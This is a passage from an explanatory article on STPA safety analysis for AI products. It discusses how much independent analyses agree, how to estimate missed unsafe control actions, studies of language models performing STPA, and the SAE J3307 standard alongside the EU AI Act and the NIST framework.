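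Both teams listed the same four losses, in a different order. Their hazards were also similar, except that the defenders missed the hazard of a drone becoming uncontrollable. They differed much more on details. The attackers devised 21 attacks, 11 of which the defenders had not anticipated. Ten of the 21 would have succeeded at least partly. The drones investigated anything ambiguous, so one of these attacks would have lured a drone away from the real intruder.

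This was one exercise on paper, and the attackers had a different task, so it doesn't measure how much two analysts with the same task would disagree. It suggests that a reviewer who compares only losses and hazards will overestimate the agreement. In an image product, two teams could both list "the image is unsafe" but expect users to get past the filters in completely different ways.

STPA has no test that tells an analyst when the list is complete. The four types of UCA cover every way an action can be unsafe, but not every action or context that an analyst might overlook. Two analysts who work separately can at least estimate what they have missed, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one finds 30 UCAs, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is

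30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

Together they have found 36, so about four are missing. The estimate assumes that the analysts miss entries independently. If neither knows anything about medical pictures, both will miss the same entries and the estimate will be too low.

### Can language models do the analysis?

Studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about how well language models perform STPA. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses in the analyses that ChatGPT and Gemini each carried out on their own, though ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive and followed the instructions better. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool in which language models complete individual tasks, and reports high accuracy in tests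 on real analyses by engineers and researchers. These results are compatible because completing part of an analysis is easier than doing all of it. Models have also improved considerably since then, so the weaknesses may now be smaller.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* reports newer results. Its tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system with models from five companies, and runs were stable when the settings were fixed. This stability is useful for an audit, but a model can still make the same omission every time. The tool also checks the finished analysis for vague wording, unverified standards and broken links between entries, and it blocks export of a report with errors unless an engineer gives a written reason. Such checks would have caught the undefined hazard column in the 2023 image study.

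The tool's results depended on the strength of its models. In one experiment, the researchers used the tool to analyse its own design and counted how many of their safety principles appeared in the result. A strong pair of models covered 18 of the 21 principles for writing an analysis and all eight for governing the tool. A weaker pair covered 12 and three. These scores overstate how much the models found on their own, because their instructions included the principles and the count relied on matching words.

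The same project shows how hard it is to measure agreement between analyses. Its first version compared the labels of entries and reported total disagreement whenever two models used different names for the same controller. A later version divides the number of words two entries share by the number of distinct words across the two, and counts a score above 0.4 as a match. "Filter passes harmful image" and "classifier passes harmful picture" share two of six words, which gives 0.33, so the tool would treat them as different findings. A method that compares meanings found match rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher for most kinds of entry. Unless people check the matches, a study of disagreement between analysts, human or not, could therefore produce very different results depending on the matching method.

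### Do standards or regulators require it?

In March 2025, the engineering body SAE published J3307, a standard that sets out what an analyst in any industry must do to claim a compliant STPA. According to Thomas and Young, SAE wrote it because government bodies, large organisations and supply chains had begun to require STPA, and contracts needed a standard to cite. J3307 isn't specific to AI and doesn't oblige anyone to carry out an STPA.

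The main AI rules are less specific about method. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks, which a company could do with STPA, FMEA or something else. An ordinary image generator usually falls outside the high-risk category. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework is voluntary and leaves the choice of technique to the organisation. For now, a customer is more likely than a regulator to require STPA from an image developer. For example, a hospital that buys an image product for its leaflets could write J3307 into the contract.
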